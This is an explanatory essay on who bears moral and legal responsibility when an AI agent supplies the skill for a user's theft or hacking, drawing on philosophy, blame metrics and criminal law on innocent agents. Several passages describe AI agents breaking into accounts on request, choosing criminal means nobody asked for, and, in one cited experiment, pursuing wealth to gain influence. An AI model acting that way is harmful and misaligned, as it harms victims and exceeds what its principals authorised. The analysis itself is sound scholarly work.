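# Who is responsible when an AI supplies the skill for a user's harmful act?

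## What changes when an AI supplies the skill behind a harmful act?

Responsibility for AI-assisted harm is a problem in moral philosophy, criminal law and tort law, under which injured people claim compensation. The problem is harder when the user could not have done the harm alone. A thief who could not open a safe used to have to learn how or recruit someone who knew. That person could refuse, and a court could punish them if they helped. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can now take the recruit's place in some crimes. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a novice had breached 14 companies by having agents from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI do the work.

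Suppose a user wants money that belongs to a company, but he cannot write a program and would not know how to break into a network. He types a request into an AI system, and some hours later the money is in an account he controls.

The case has four parties: the user, who gave the instruction; the AI system, which carried it out; the developer, which built and released the system; and the victim, the company that lost its money. If a different business offers the system to the public, that business is the deployer. Although nobody who works for the developer has heard of the theft, Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, counts the developer as a third participant in the exchange between user and AI, because it determines what the system can do and writes the standing instructions that apply to every user's request.

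### Cause, moral responsibility and liability

"Who is responsible?" can refer to causal or moral responsibility, among other things. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, by Lauwaert and Oimann, illustrates the difference with a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison in a laboratory. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles, breaking the tube and killing her colleagues, she is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that led to their deaths. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, meaning she is a proper candidate for blame or punishment. Moral responsibility comes in degrees, and it doesn't always lead to blame or punishment, since a person can be responsible for something too trivial to punish or for something good.

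Liability, which Lauwaert and Oimann leave to lawyers, is what someone may have to pay or suffer, legally or morally, because of an outcome. Liability and blame can each occur without the other. An employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's carelessness without having done anything wrong, and a would-be thief whose transfer fails may deserve plenty of blame but owe the company no compensation.

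In the running example, the user, the system and the developer are all causally responsible, and perhaps so is whoever at the company forgot to update its software. This makes them candidates for blame, but it doesn't show that any of them is to blame.

Lauwaert and Oimann also discuss role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, such as a teacher's duty to keep a classroom safe. They argue that developers of autonomous systems have such duties, and heavier ones than other engineers, because they hand over decisions that nobody can fully predict. These duties affect moral responsibility, because a developer that should have tested for a danger and did not can be blamed for what the test would have caught.

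### What makes someone more or less responsible

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, must have been able to know what might follow, and must have acted freely. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, although philosophers often treat them as pass or fail. When treated as matters of degree, they become three dimensions along which responsibility varies: causal contribution, foresight, and control over the action.

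An AI most obviously changes how much the user contributes causally to the harm. Lauwaert and Oimann compare a soldier who shoots a terror suspect with a pistol to one who orders a drone to fire after the drone has searched for the target and, because of a manufacturing fault, found the wrong man. They expect that most people would call the second soldier responsible, but less so than the first, because he relied on information the drone gathered. The comparison applies less well to a user who contributed one sentence to a theft that took thousands of operations, because the soldier did not get what he intended, while the user got exactly what he asked for.

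Computing also makes it hard to trace who contributed what. The Stanford Encyclopedia's standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing and a bad interface, among other failings, and could not easily blame any one person.

Control over the action is easier to judge for the humans than for the AI system. Nobody forced the user to make the request or the developer to release the product. Calling the system "autonomous" can mislead because the word has two meanings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, computer scientists use it for a machine that can perform complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop, while moral philosophers use it for someone who acts on authentic thoughts and motivations of their own. An AI agent can have a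 great deal of the first kind of autonomy while the second remains in doubt. Confusing the two can also be profitable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that the people who design and operate agents might point to the agents' autonomy to absolve themselves.

Responsibility also doesn't require control over everything that happens after one acts. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk, drives anyway, has a seizure and hits a cyclist. He controlled the decision to drive, even though he had no control of the wheel at the moment of impact. The user who presses "enter" and goes to bed is in much the same position.

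Foresight includes what a person should have known as well as what they knew, so a driver who runs a red light cannot plead ignorance of the rule. The user foresaw that the company would lose its money, though he had no idea how. The developer's foresight is broader but less specific. It may know that its system can break into payment systems and that some of its millions of users will try, without knowing anything about this user or this company. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) makes the same distinction about the developer in its experiments on how people assign blame for a hacking.

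The user had a lot of control and foresight but did only a small share of the work. The developer made the work possible and freely chose to release the system, but it foresaw only a type of harm, not the particular act.

### Five levels of replacement

How much the AI does varies considerably from case to case, and five steps mark the main differences. Below, saying that the system "chooses" something means only that its output settled the matter, whether or not it has a mind.

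1. The AI informs. The user asks how thieves get money out of companies, and the system explains in general terms. He still has to make a plan and carry it out.
2. The AI plans. He names the company, and the system drafts a scheme to fit it. He must perform each step himself and, with his abilities, will quite likely fail.
3. The AI executes means the user chose. He tells the system to break into the company's accounts and transfer the money, and it does so.
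4. The AI chooses the means. He says only that he wants the company's money. The system breaks into the accounts, when it might instead have sent the finance department a false invoice.
5. The AI chooses the end. He asked for help with his household budget, and the system took up getting the company's money as a goal of its own.

Carro and Lagnado used a very similar case in their experiments, in which the harm was the hacking of bank accounts. Their three main versions match the top three levels. In the first, the user tells the AI to generate money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user tells it only to generate money, and the AI comes up with the idea of hacking. In the third, the AI works out that wealth would increase its influence in society and hacks the accounts to gain that influence.

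By level 3, the AI already supplies all the technical skill. At levels 4 and 5, it also takes over decisions. Whether responsibility shifts to the AI is therefore two questions, one about skill and one about decisions, and an argument that answers one may not help with the other. Level 4 needs further care because it covers users with very different aims. The man in the running example knows that the money is not his and leaves only the method open. Carro and Lagnado's user wanted money, which is not criminal in itself, and the result was a crime he had not asked for.

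Anthropic draws similar lines in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. The document holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour, and treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that comes about through another person's free action. It illustrates the first principle with a financial adviser, who is more culpable for moving a client's funds into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's orders. It illustrates the second with a locksmith, who is more culpable for breaking into a house than for teaching a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

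The locksmith comparison separates level 1 from level 3, and the adviser comparison separates level 3 from the levels above it. A system at level 3 is more responsible than one at level 1 because it does the harm directly, but less responsible than one at a higher level because it acts under orders. Anthropic adds that a user who gives false context to get help, such as claiming that the target company hired him to test its defences, takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. This is a sensible enough reading of ordinary morality, though Anthropic has a stake in the answer.

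### Skill, labour and intent

An AI replaces skill when it does something its user could not have done, and it replaces labour when it saves the user time on work they could have done themselves. News reports tend to conflate the two, and a South Korean case from October 2026 shows why they need to be distinguished carefully. Police in Seoul arrested seven people over the theft of more than eight million personal records from about 90 organisations. 何 (2026) reports in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* that the alleged ringleader, aged 32, had no formal training in computing, and that he broke into 60 companies in 44 days after he started using a coding agent and an automated intrusion-testing system. Police said that attacks on this scale used to need a group of hackers.

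The case resembles the running example, except that the hacker already had the skill. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) adds that he had learned to hack while carrying out mock attacks for a security company. The totals also imply that he had broken into about 30 organisations in the year before he used the new tools. The AI made him many times faster and did work for which he would otherwise have needed accomplices.

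Replaced intent occurs when the system supplies a means or an end that nobody asked for. In Krook's first scenario, for example, a user gives an agent a lawful objective, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime. This can happen to an expert as easily as to a novice, so replaced intent is not an extreme form of replaced skill.

Researchers who want to measure what an AI adds speak of uplift: the rise in a user's chance of success with the AI, compared with the best alternative available to them. The comparison is essential, because a system that repeats what any search engine would have turned up has added nothing. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express it as a ratio,

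U = HAI / H

where HAI is how well people perform a harmful task (or a safe stand-in for it) with the AI, and H is how well they perform with ordinary tools such as web search. If practised thieves succeed in 20 attempts out of 100 without the AI and in 60 with it, U is 3. For the user in the running example H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a "novel-capability flag" and think it deserves the closest scrutiny of all. As a warning light that is reasonable. As a measure it is crude, since U is infinite whether the AI raises the novice's chances to 1 in 100 or to 90.

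Their design also has the AI attempt the task alone. If it does as well alone as it does with a person, the person was only relaying its output. This is a fair test of whether the AI has fully replaced the person's skill, and the user at level 3 would presumably add nothing. But the test cannot measure his one contribution, which was the wish to rob this company.

An AI can also replace all of a user's skill but provide little uplift. If the user could have hired a criminal to do the same job at a price he could afford, the AI has hardly improved his prospects. Skilled attackers can gain uplift too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that AI raised the risk in nearly all the attack scenarios it modelled, with no clear sign of a strong link between the attacker's capability and the size of the increase. Those figures are estimates, partly from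 human experts and partly from language models simulating experts.

Anyone comparing such studies should check how each one defines the word. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations define it in conflicting ways. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute looks at bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model to the next.

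### Four positions

The literature contains four competing answers to who is responsible. Some of them are incompatible only if more responsibility for one party must mean less for the others, which philosophers dispute.

The most familiar view is that the AI is a tool and the user is responsible for everything it does on their instructions. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) comes close to this view, drawing an analogy with the law on delegating to a human agent. It argues that the user remains responsible for foreseeable actions and can never transfer that responsibility entirely to the model's provider or the toolmaker.

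Others hold that responsibility moves to the developer along with the skill, because the skill is the developer's product. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when a high-risk system does wrong, a risk its developer created has come true, and that the law should look first at the developer when the user is naive.

The system itself might bear some of the responsibility, because it performs the act and sometimes chooses it. Lauwaert and Oimann call this idea absurd for present machines, which blame and punishment cannot affect, but leave it open for future ones.

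The remaining position is that some harms leave a responsibility gap, where someone seems answerable but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Krook describes how such a gap could arise: the law cannot hold the system responsible, and neither the developer nor the user who prompted it could predict what it would do.

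## Is responsibility a fixed amount to be shared out?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that an outcome does not come with a fixed amount of responsibility, so one party can bear more without the others bearing less. Alex Kaiserman has since named the assumption of a fixed amount the pie fallacy. Someone makes this assumption if they conclude that a user bears only ten per cent of the responsibility for robbing a company because an AI did ninety per cent of the work. Some cognitive behavioural therapists also treat responsibility this way when they ask patients with strong feelings of guilt to draw a pie chart of everyone who had a part in a past event.

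On their view, how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between them. Other people can still change those facts. If someone secretly drugs a man and he attacks a stranger, he isn't responsible for the attack, because he had no control over what he did. If they are right, proving that a developer is heavily responsible for a theft does nothing to excuse the thief.

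### Three shootings

Kaiserman tests the assumption on three cases.

- One assassin: A shoots the victim, who dies.
- Two assassins: A and B shoot at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed the victim.
- Two assassins and a hardy victim: A and B shoot at the same moment, but this victim is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. Neither assassin knows this.

A has the same intention and knowledge whether he shoots alone or with B, so only a difference in his causal contribution could change his responsibility. When either bullet would have killed, his contribution is also the same, since he still fired a bullet that was enough to kill and B only added a second sufficient cause. If there were a fixed amount of responsibility for a death, B's shot would reduce A's share, which is hard to believe.

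Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about the hardy victim. Zimmerman thinks A is no less responsible than in an ordinary shooting. Every shooting depends on other conditions, such as the absence of a wall or a bulletproof vest, and he sees no reason why it should matter that one of them is another person's act. Kaiserman answers that we treat the missing wall as background and the other bullet as a cause. A's bullet only contributed to the death, so A is less responsible for it. But B's responsibility is not what reduces A's, because A would be less responsible by the same amount if the second gun had gone off by itself.

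The theft from the company resembles the shooting of the hardy victim, because neither the request nor the AI alone would have emptied the account. Zimmerman would hold the user fully responsible, and Kaiserman somewhat less than fully, if the AI counts as a cause rather than background. Few people would think a burglar less responsible because he needed an unlocked door. People may come to see an AI system that anyone can rent for a monthly fee as background, like the door, rather than as a cause, like a second gunman.

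### Acting through someone else

The user acts through the AI, and the developer's decision to release the AI harms the company only through the user. These actions form a chain, whereas the gunmen act side by side. Kaiserman has separate cases for such chains.

Suppose A plants a bomb outside the victim's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. B, another enemy of the victim, happens to walk past and relights it, and the victim dies. A seems much less responsible than if the fuse had burned down the first time. He seems less responsible in the same way if lightning relights the fuse, and lightning cannot take over anyone's responsibility, so the reduction need not come from B taking over some of A's. Kaiserman's explanation is that what A did was not enough, in the circumstances, to kill the victim.

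When the user tells a working system to take the company's money and it does so, he is like someone whose fuse has burned down. He may have no idea how the system got into the accounts, but that hardly reduces his responsibility. Someone who kills with a gun is no less responsible for the death because the gun works by an electrical mechanism he has never heard of. Now suppose the system refuses, the user gives up, and a week later a software fault makes the system resume the abandoned task. The user is then in A's position after the lightning strike, whether or not the system counts as an agent.

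Whether an act was enough "in the circumstances" depends on which circumstances people take for granted. Kaiserman thinks people take for granted what is normal, which can mean what usually happens, what works as designed or what the rules allow. If a reckless driver loses control of a car and a passenger breaks a leg jumping out, jumping was the reasonable thing to do, and the driver is fully responsible for the injury.

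This test gives no clear answer for the developer. The rules forbid asking for help with a theft, so the request isn't part of the normal background, and the release of the system merely contributed to the loss. But such requests are statistically normal among millions of users, and the developer knows this. The decision to release the system also affects how many people become thieves. Tadros (2020) argues in *Distributing Responsibility* that social decisions of this kind can be unfair to the future wrongdoers, because being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person.

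Another question about the chain is whether the person who acts is less responsible because someone else set him up to do it. Suppose a villain wants one man dead, and sends a runaway trolley towards ten people because he knows that B will divert it onto a track where it will kill only that man. B would act for the same reason if the trolley had broken loose by accident, so Kaiserman concludes that he is equally responsible for the death in both cases, though he may well deserve praise for saving the ten. If the villain instead hypnotises B into diverting the trolley, B is not responsible, because he is not responding to reasons.

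A user's order would therefore not by itself excuse an AI system. The system's responsibility depends on whether it responds to reasons for and against what it does. If it does not, it resembles the hypnotised man and has no responsibility. If it does, and if such a system can be responsible for anything, obeying the user does not reduce its responsibility. In either case, the user is no less responsible.

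### Why compensation has to add up

Compensation, by contrast, is limited to the loss. If the theft cost the company $1 million, the company can claim $1 million in total, however many people are fully responsible. Punishment has no such limit, and a court that convicts two people of the same murder does not halve each person's sentence.

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, uses two versions of a case to show that responsibility can total more than 100 per cent even when compensation does not. Big Corp and Little Corp each start a fire by neglecting their equipment. In the first version, the fires are small and would have died out separately, but they merge and burn down Greta's house. If Big Corp contributed 0.4 and Little Corp 0.6, Greta can claim 40 per cent of her losses from Big Corp and 60 per cent from Little Corp. In the second version, both fires are large, and either would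 have done all the damage alone. Each company is then fully liable, and Greta can claim all her losses from either. Once one has paid, the other owes nothing because there is no loss left to repair. The degrees of liability sum to 2, but Greta receives only what she lost.

*Partial Liability* (Kaiserman 2017) defends the general rule that a wrongdoer should be liable only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to the loss. This rule can be hard on victims. If the thief has spent the money and the developer's wrongdoing contributed 40 per cent to the theft, the company recovers 40 per cent of its loss and bears the rest, even if the developer could easily pay it all. Under joint and several liability, which many courts apply, the company could collect the full amount from the developer.

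Kaiserman accepts that the uncompensated victim suffers an injustice, but thinks the state should remedy it, since tort law exists to make people correct their wrongs, not to spread losses. This reply works only for people who share that view of tort law. People who judge the law by its consequences will object to a rule that leaves victims uncompensated whenever the thief can't pay, which will often be the case.

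### Measuring a contribution

Figures such as 0.4 and 0.6 have to come from somewhere. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, argues that causation itself does not come in degrees, but that several events can contribute to different extents to causing the same outcome. A group of events causes an outcome together if the whole group is enough for it, in the circumstances, and no smaller part of the group is. For events C1 to Cn that together caused an outcome E,

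contribution of Ci = P(E | Ci) / [P(E | C1) + … + P(E | Cn)]

where P(E | Ci) is the chance of the outcome given that event, with the background held fixed. To keep coincidences from distorting the result, Kaiserman calculates each chance as if someone had stepped in and made that event happen.

The contributions within a group always sum to 1, like slices of a pie, but more than one group can cause the same outcome. Kaiserman imagines a committee of four in which one member has two votes and the others have one each. All four vote for a motion that needs three of the five votes to pass, and it leads to an employee's injury. Four groups had just enough votes to pass it, since the member with two votes could have joined any one of the others, or the other three could have passed it together.

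If each member had an even chance of voting in favour, the chance of the injury is 0.875 given the senior member's vote and 0.625 given a junior member's. When the senior member is paired with a junior, the senior contributes 0.875/1.5, or about 0.58, and the junior about 0.42. In the group of three juniors, each contributes a third. Kaiserman would hold each member liable at the highest figure that applies to them, and those figures add up to well over 1.

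Suppose that the user's request and the release of the system were enough for the theft together but not separately, and that neither affected the chance of the other. Suppose also that the chance of such a system being on the market was 0.5 and the chance that this man would try to use it was 0.1. The chance of the theft was then 0.5 given his request and 0.1 given the release, so the request contributed 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and the release 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. If the outcome is instead a theft by anyone, and the chance that somebody would try was 0.9, the release contributed 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. With these invented numbers, the developer is a minor contributor to this man's theft but the main contributor to a theft happening at all.

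Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close an outcome came to depending on one event. The event's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. Anything that did not help cause the outcome scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning voter could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any single vote mattered, and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

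This reverses Kaiserman's verdicts on the two assassins. When either bullet alone would have killed, the death depends on A's shot only if B holds fire, so k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2. When both bullets are needed, the death already depends on A's shot, so his degree is 1.

The 1/2 looks like an instance of the pie fallacy, since A loses half his responsibility merely because B fired too. A more charitable reading is that the formula measures how much the outcome depended on what A did, rather than how responsible he was. Kaiserman distinguishes making a difference to an outcome from contributing to it. Every vote on the committee contributed to the injury, even though no single vote made any difference to it.

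A developer might argue that its system made no difference because the thief would otherwise have used a competitor's. Chockler and Halpern discuss a parallel case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we can reasonably imagine Billy missing, and 1/2 if his aim is too good for that. The developer's excuse likewise depends on how certain it is that the thief would have switched to the competitor and succeeded. At best, the excuse reduces the developer's degree of responsibility without bringing it to zero.

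### Dividing a fixed total

Some groups do harm that no single member could have prevented. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) considers 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects plenty of the others to overfish, so his own restraint would achieve almost nothing, and a measure that looks at him alone assigns him almost no blame. Yet together the fishermen could have saved the fish if they had an easy way to coordinate. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assign blame to the group first, based on how far its members could have lowered the chance of the harm and how much they would have had to sacrifice to do so. They then divide that blame among the members.

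They impose three conditions on the division. The individual shares must sum to the group's blame (efficiency). Renaming the members must not change anyone's share (symmetry). If a member adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, that member's share must be at least as large in the first situation (strong monotonicity). The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Each member's share is the amount of blame that member adds on joining the group, averaged over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

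The efficiency axiom formalises the assumption that responsibility is a fixed amount to be shared out. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that some philosophers would reject it. One such philosopher, Cooper, compared a group's wrongdoing to a stew whose flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, so that nobody can say how much of the flavour each ingredient supplied.

The three methods give A the following scores, assuming that the two shots were equally likely to kill.

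| Measure | One assassin | Either bullet enough | Both bullets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiserman | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the Shapley value makes the two assassins' scores sum to 1 every time.

### The user and the AI in numbers

The Shapley value is easy to work out for the theft if the system and its developer count as one party, the AI side. Let v be the chance that the theft succeeds with a given set of parties. Then

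user's share = ½ × v(user) + ½ × [v(both) − v(AI)]

and the AI side's share is whatever remains of v(both).

Suppose the novice has a 0.02 chance of success without the AI, the AI would never attempt the theft without him, and together they have a 0.60 chance. If he joins first, he adds 0.02 and the AI side then adds 0.58. If the AI side joins first, it adds nothing and he then adds 0.60. Averaged over the two orders, his contribution is 0.31 and the AI side's is 0.29. Friedenberg and Halpern would measure how far each party could have lowered the chance of the theft by staying out, but the shares are the same if neither would lose anything by doing so.

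| Case | User alone | AI alone | Together | User's share | AI side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.02 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Expert | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.025 |
| Novice with an AI that may act unasked | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

The AI side's share is tiny when the user is an expert. It is more than ten times larger when the user is a novice, but it cannot exceed half as long as nothing happens without the user. It exceeds half in the last row, where the AI might try to take the company's money on its own.

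These shares depend on two choices that have nothing to do with anyone's conduct. One is how many parties to count. If the system and the developer count separately, and neither can do anything without the other, the novice's share drops from 0.31 to 0.21, and the system and the developer get 0.19 each. The novice appears less responsible because the list of parties is longer, even though he has done nothing different.

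The other choice is how to define "alone". Here it means that nobody gives the AI the goal of robbing the company. In the tests that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, it means that the AI gets the task but no further help. Under that definition, a system that could do the whole job would have a chance of 0.60 "alone", and the novice's share would drop to 0.01.

The total amount of responsibility need not be fixed. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, ties a person's responsibility for an outcome to how much their choice raised its chance. Someone who punctures a sound tyre is more responsible for the flat than someone who punctures one in very poor condition. Vallentyne's baseline takes account of everything the person might have chosen, but here it is enough to compare what each party did with staying out altogether. The novice raised the chance of the theft from 0 to 0.60,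 and the AI side raised it from 0.02 to 0.60, a rise of 0.58. The two rises add up to 1.18, almost twice the chance of the theft. This is not a mistake, because each party was close to indispensable.

Measured this way, the expert and the novice each raised the chance from 0 to 0.60. When a novice replaces the expert, the AI side's figure grows from 0.05 to 0.58, but the user's does not fall. His Shapley share drops from 0.575 to 0.31 only because the shares must sum to 0.60. Replacing the user's skill therefore adds to the AI side's contribution without reducing his. His contribution falls only when the AI replaces his intent. If it might have acted unasked, his request raised the chance only from 0.30 to 0.60.

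### What the numbers leave out

A security tester hired to attack the company's accounts could type the same request as the thief, with the same chances of success. The formula would also give the tester 0.31, because it doesn't include intent. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and note that moral questions require both. They point out that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether dropping the bombs was wrong also requires asking what else he could have done.

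Chockler and Halpern's separate measure of blame does take foresight into account. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that one of them has live bullets but not which one. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had them, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may prefer to judge blame by what a person should have believed. That standard would count against a developer that skipped its safety tests.

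Friedenberg and Halpern also allow for the cost of acting otherwise. In their example of a committee that fails to pass a bill, a member's blame rises from 0.073 to 0.120 when the cost of changing her vote drops from 2,000 to 500. By the same reasoning, a developer that could have blocked the theft with a cheap filter is more to blame than one that would have had to severely damage its product.

People don't always have a duty to do what they could easily have done, and Friedenberg and Halpern leave legal norms for later work. Suppose the list of parties includes the electricity company that powers the developer's data centre. The system cannot run without power, so the electricity company's Shapley share equals the AI side's. Unlike the electricity company, however, the developer had a duty to find out whether its system would rob people on request.

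## Does a user without the skill still commit the act?

Many philosophers hold that people do something intentionally only if they succeed through skill or control. A beginner at darts who hits the bullseye on her first throw wanted to hit it and tried to, but most people would hesitate to say that she hit it intentionally. The user in the running example seems obviously to have robbed the company, but he has no skill at breaking into accounts. If his theft is like her bullseye, he has the strange defence that he did not intentionally take the company's money, even though he wanted it and got it.

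### Luck and control

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser published a detailed account of this kind in 1994. On their account, a person acts intentionally only if their plan works because they had some control over the result, not by chance. Quillien's *Luck and intentional action* describes a case that challenges this requirement. A man stops a nuclear reactor from exploding by guessing a ten-digit password. He has no control over whether his guess is right, but participants in an experiment by Thomas Nadelhoffer judged that he prevented the explosion intentionally.

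Quillien thinks that people are judging how strongly someone's desire for an outcome caused it. If the desire was a strong cause, the outcome would not have happened without that desire, and would still have happened if circumstances had been slightly different. The beginner's desire to hit the bullseye was a weak cause, since a slightly different grip would have sent the dart into the wall. Practice would have made her success more dependable, but other things can make success more dependable too. Ericson and colleagues asked people about children who wanted a pink gumball and got one from a machine that dispenses gumballs at random. People were more likely to call the result intentional when the machine held more pink ones, although skill made no difference to any child's chances.

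A capable AI makes the user likely to succeed, as the well-stocked machine does for the child. If the company had changed its passwords the night before, the AI would have looked for another way in. A user whose AI succeeds only once in a hundred attempts is closer to the beginner at darts. So if two users type the same words with the same aim, the one with the better AI takes the money more intentionally. People judged the gumball case in much the same way.

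A user who doubts that he will succeed may still act intentionally. Mele and Cushman told participants about Earl, an excellent bowler who mistakes ordinary wooden pins for stone ones and believes he has almost no chance of knocking them down. He knocks them down easily, and most participants said that he did so intentionally.

### One action under many descriptions

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) argues that one action can have many descriptions, and that a person may know what they are doing under some of them but not others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with the same blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally.

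In Anscombe's example, a man moves a pump handle up and down. In doing so, he pumps water, fills a house's tank, and poisons the people who live there. Each time we ask him why, his answer redescribes the same action and gives a further intention. The user's answers would form a similar series. He is typing to instruct an AI, he is instructing it so that it will break into the company's accounts, and he wants it to break in to get the money. "Exploiting a flaw in the payroll software" may also describe what he is doing, but he has never heard of the flaw, so he does not exploit it intentionally.

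The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* ties responsibility to the descriptions of an act that a person knew, or should have known, to be true. The user knew he was taking money that wasn't his. Anscombe also considers someone who directs a project without seeing it. He can say what is happening because he gave the orders, though she asks how this can be knowledge if nobody carries them out. The user is in the same position once he presses "enter".

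Donald Davidson argued that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description. An officer who torpedoes and sinks the Bismarck, mistaking it for the Tirpitz, intended to sink the ship he fired at, so sinking the Bismarck is his act. Davidson also held that, strictly speaking, we only ever move our bodies, and that longer descriptions of our actions only add what those movements caused. An expert hacker moves her fingers and machines do the rest, just as with the novice. She knows far more about what will follow, but on this view the theft is no more her act than his.

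Joel Feinberg called this stretching of descriptions the accordion effect. Fockner (2013) recounts Feinberg's example in *What is the accordion effect?*. Peter opens a door, which startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened a door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed Paul.

The accordion effect, which lets us describe an act by its consequences, does not always apply when those consequences come about through another person. Fockner notes that causing someone to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger. In Davidson's example, Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford. Nobody would say that Jones shot Clifford, though some would say that Jones killed him. "Shoot" describes how the victim died, while "kill" means only that someone brought the death about. "Hack" is more like "shoot". If the AI counts as another agent, the user had the company hacked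 but did not hack it himself. If the AI is only a machine, the user hacked the company, much as an excavator driver digs a hole.

The choice of verb matters little. Blomberg discusses a case in which Stringer leads Omar to kill Mouzone. Perhaps "kill" doesn't cover acting through someone else's intentional action, in which case Stringer did not kill Mouzone. Blomberg argues that Stringer can still be responsible for the killing.

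### Knobe's experiments

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people stories about Jake, who fires a rifle. In some stories he needs a bullseye to win a contest, and in others he shoots at his aunt to inherit her money. Jake is either an expert with steady hands or a poor shot whose hand slips and sends the bullet wild, but the bullet hits its target in every story. The table gives the percentage of people who said he hit the bullseye, or killed his aunt, intentionally.

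| | Jake is an expert | Jake is a poor shot |
|---|---|---|
| He hits the bullseye | 79% | 28% |
| He kills his aunt | 95% | 76% |

Jake's lack of skill lowered the figure by 51 points in the contest and by only 19 in the murder. Quillien repeated the experiment with 198 people, who rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Jake acted intentionally. The average fell from 6.65 to 5.19 when he was a poor shot, and the drop was again larger in the contest. Quillien also asked whether the target was hit, or the aunt died, because Jake wanted it. The answers predicted the ratings of intention better than answers about whether he knew how to do it. To explain the murder result, Quillien proposes that people see an act as a stronger cause when it breaks a moral rule.

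Guglielmo and Malle offer a non-moral explanation, which is that hitting a person is easier than hitting a bullseye. Jake killed his aunt by pressing a trigger, which anyone can do. When Guglielmo and Malle compared tasks of equal difficulty, skill affected people's answers whether or not the act was immoral.

Most people would probably say that the novice took the money intentionally, whichever explanation is right, because theft is immoral and typing a request is as easy as pressing a trigger. But the experiments are weaker evidence about a theft in which an AI chose most of the steps, because Jake aimed and fired the gun himself. The experiments also show only when people use the word "intentionally", and a person can deserve blame for something they did not intend, as careless drivers do.

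People also distinguish between a result and the way it came about. Suppose Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison. It opens, and Bill dies. People tend to say that Joan killed Bill intentionally but not that she opened box eight intentionally, even though he dies only if that box opens. Philosophers call this Kraemer's puzzle. Quillien's solution is that Bill would have lived if Joan had not wanted him dead, but box eight might still have opened if she had wanted to open box three, because she would have pulled the same lever.

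The novice would have typed the same request whichever flaw the AI exploited, so he can take the money intentionally without intentionally exploiting that flaw.

### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal courts have long dealt with people who get others to carry out their crimes. In the English case of Michael (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse didn't, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder. The boy was an innocent agent, a guiltless person through whom a principal acts. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, stresses that the person behind an innocent agent is the perpetrator of the crime, not an accessory to the agent's act, which was no crime.

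According to *Innocent agency*, a guide to Australia's federal criminal code by the Attorney-General's Department, the prosecution must prove that the defendant procured the other person's conduct, meaning intentionally brought it about, and had the guilty state of mind the law requires for each physical element of the offence. If A intends to keep B's goods and tricks someone into fetching them from a storeroom, A commits theft as soon as that person collects them.

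The conduct must also be something that would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it, but the code does not require that he was able to do so. A man who cannot drive can therefore steal a car by tricking a driver into bringing it to him, and the user's inability to hack is likewise no defence.

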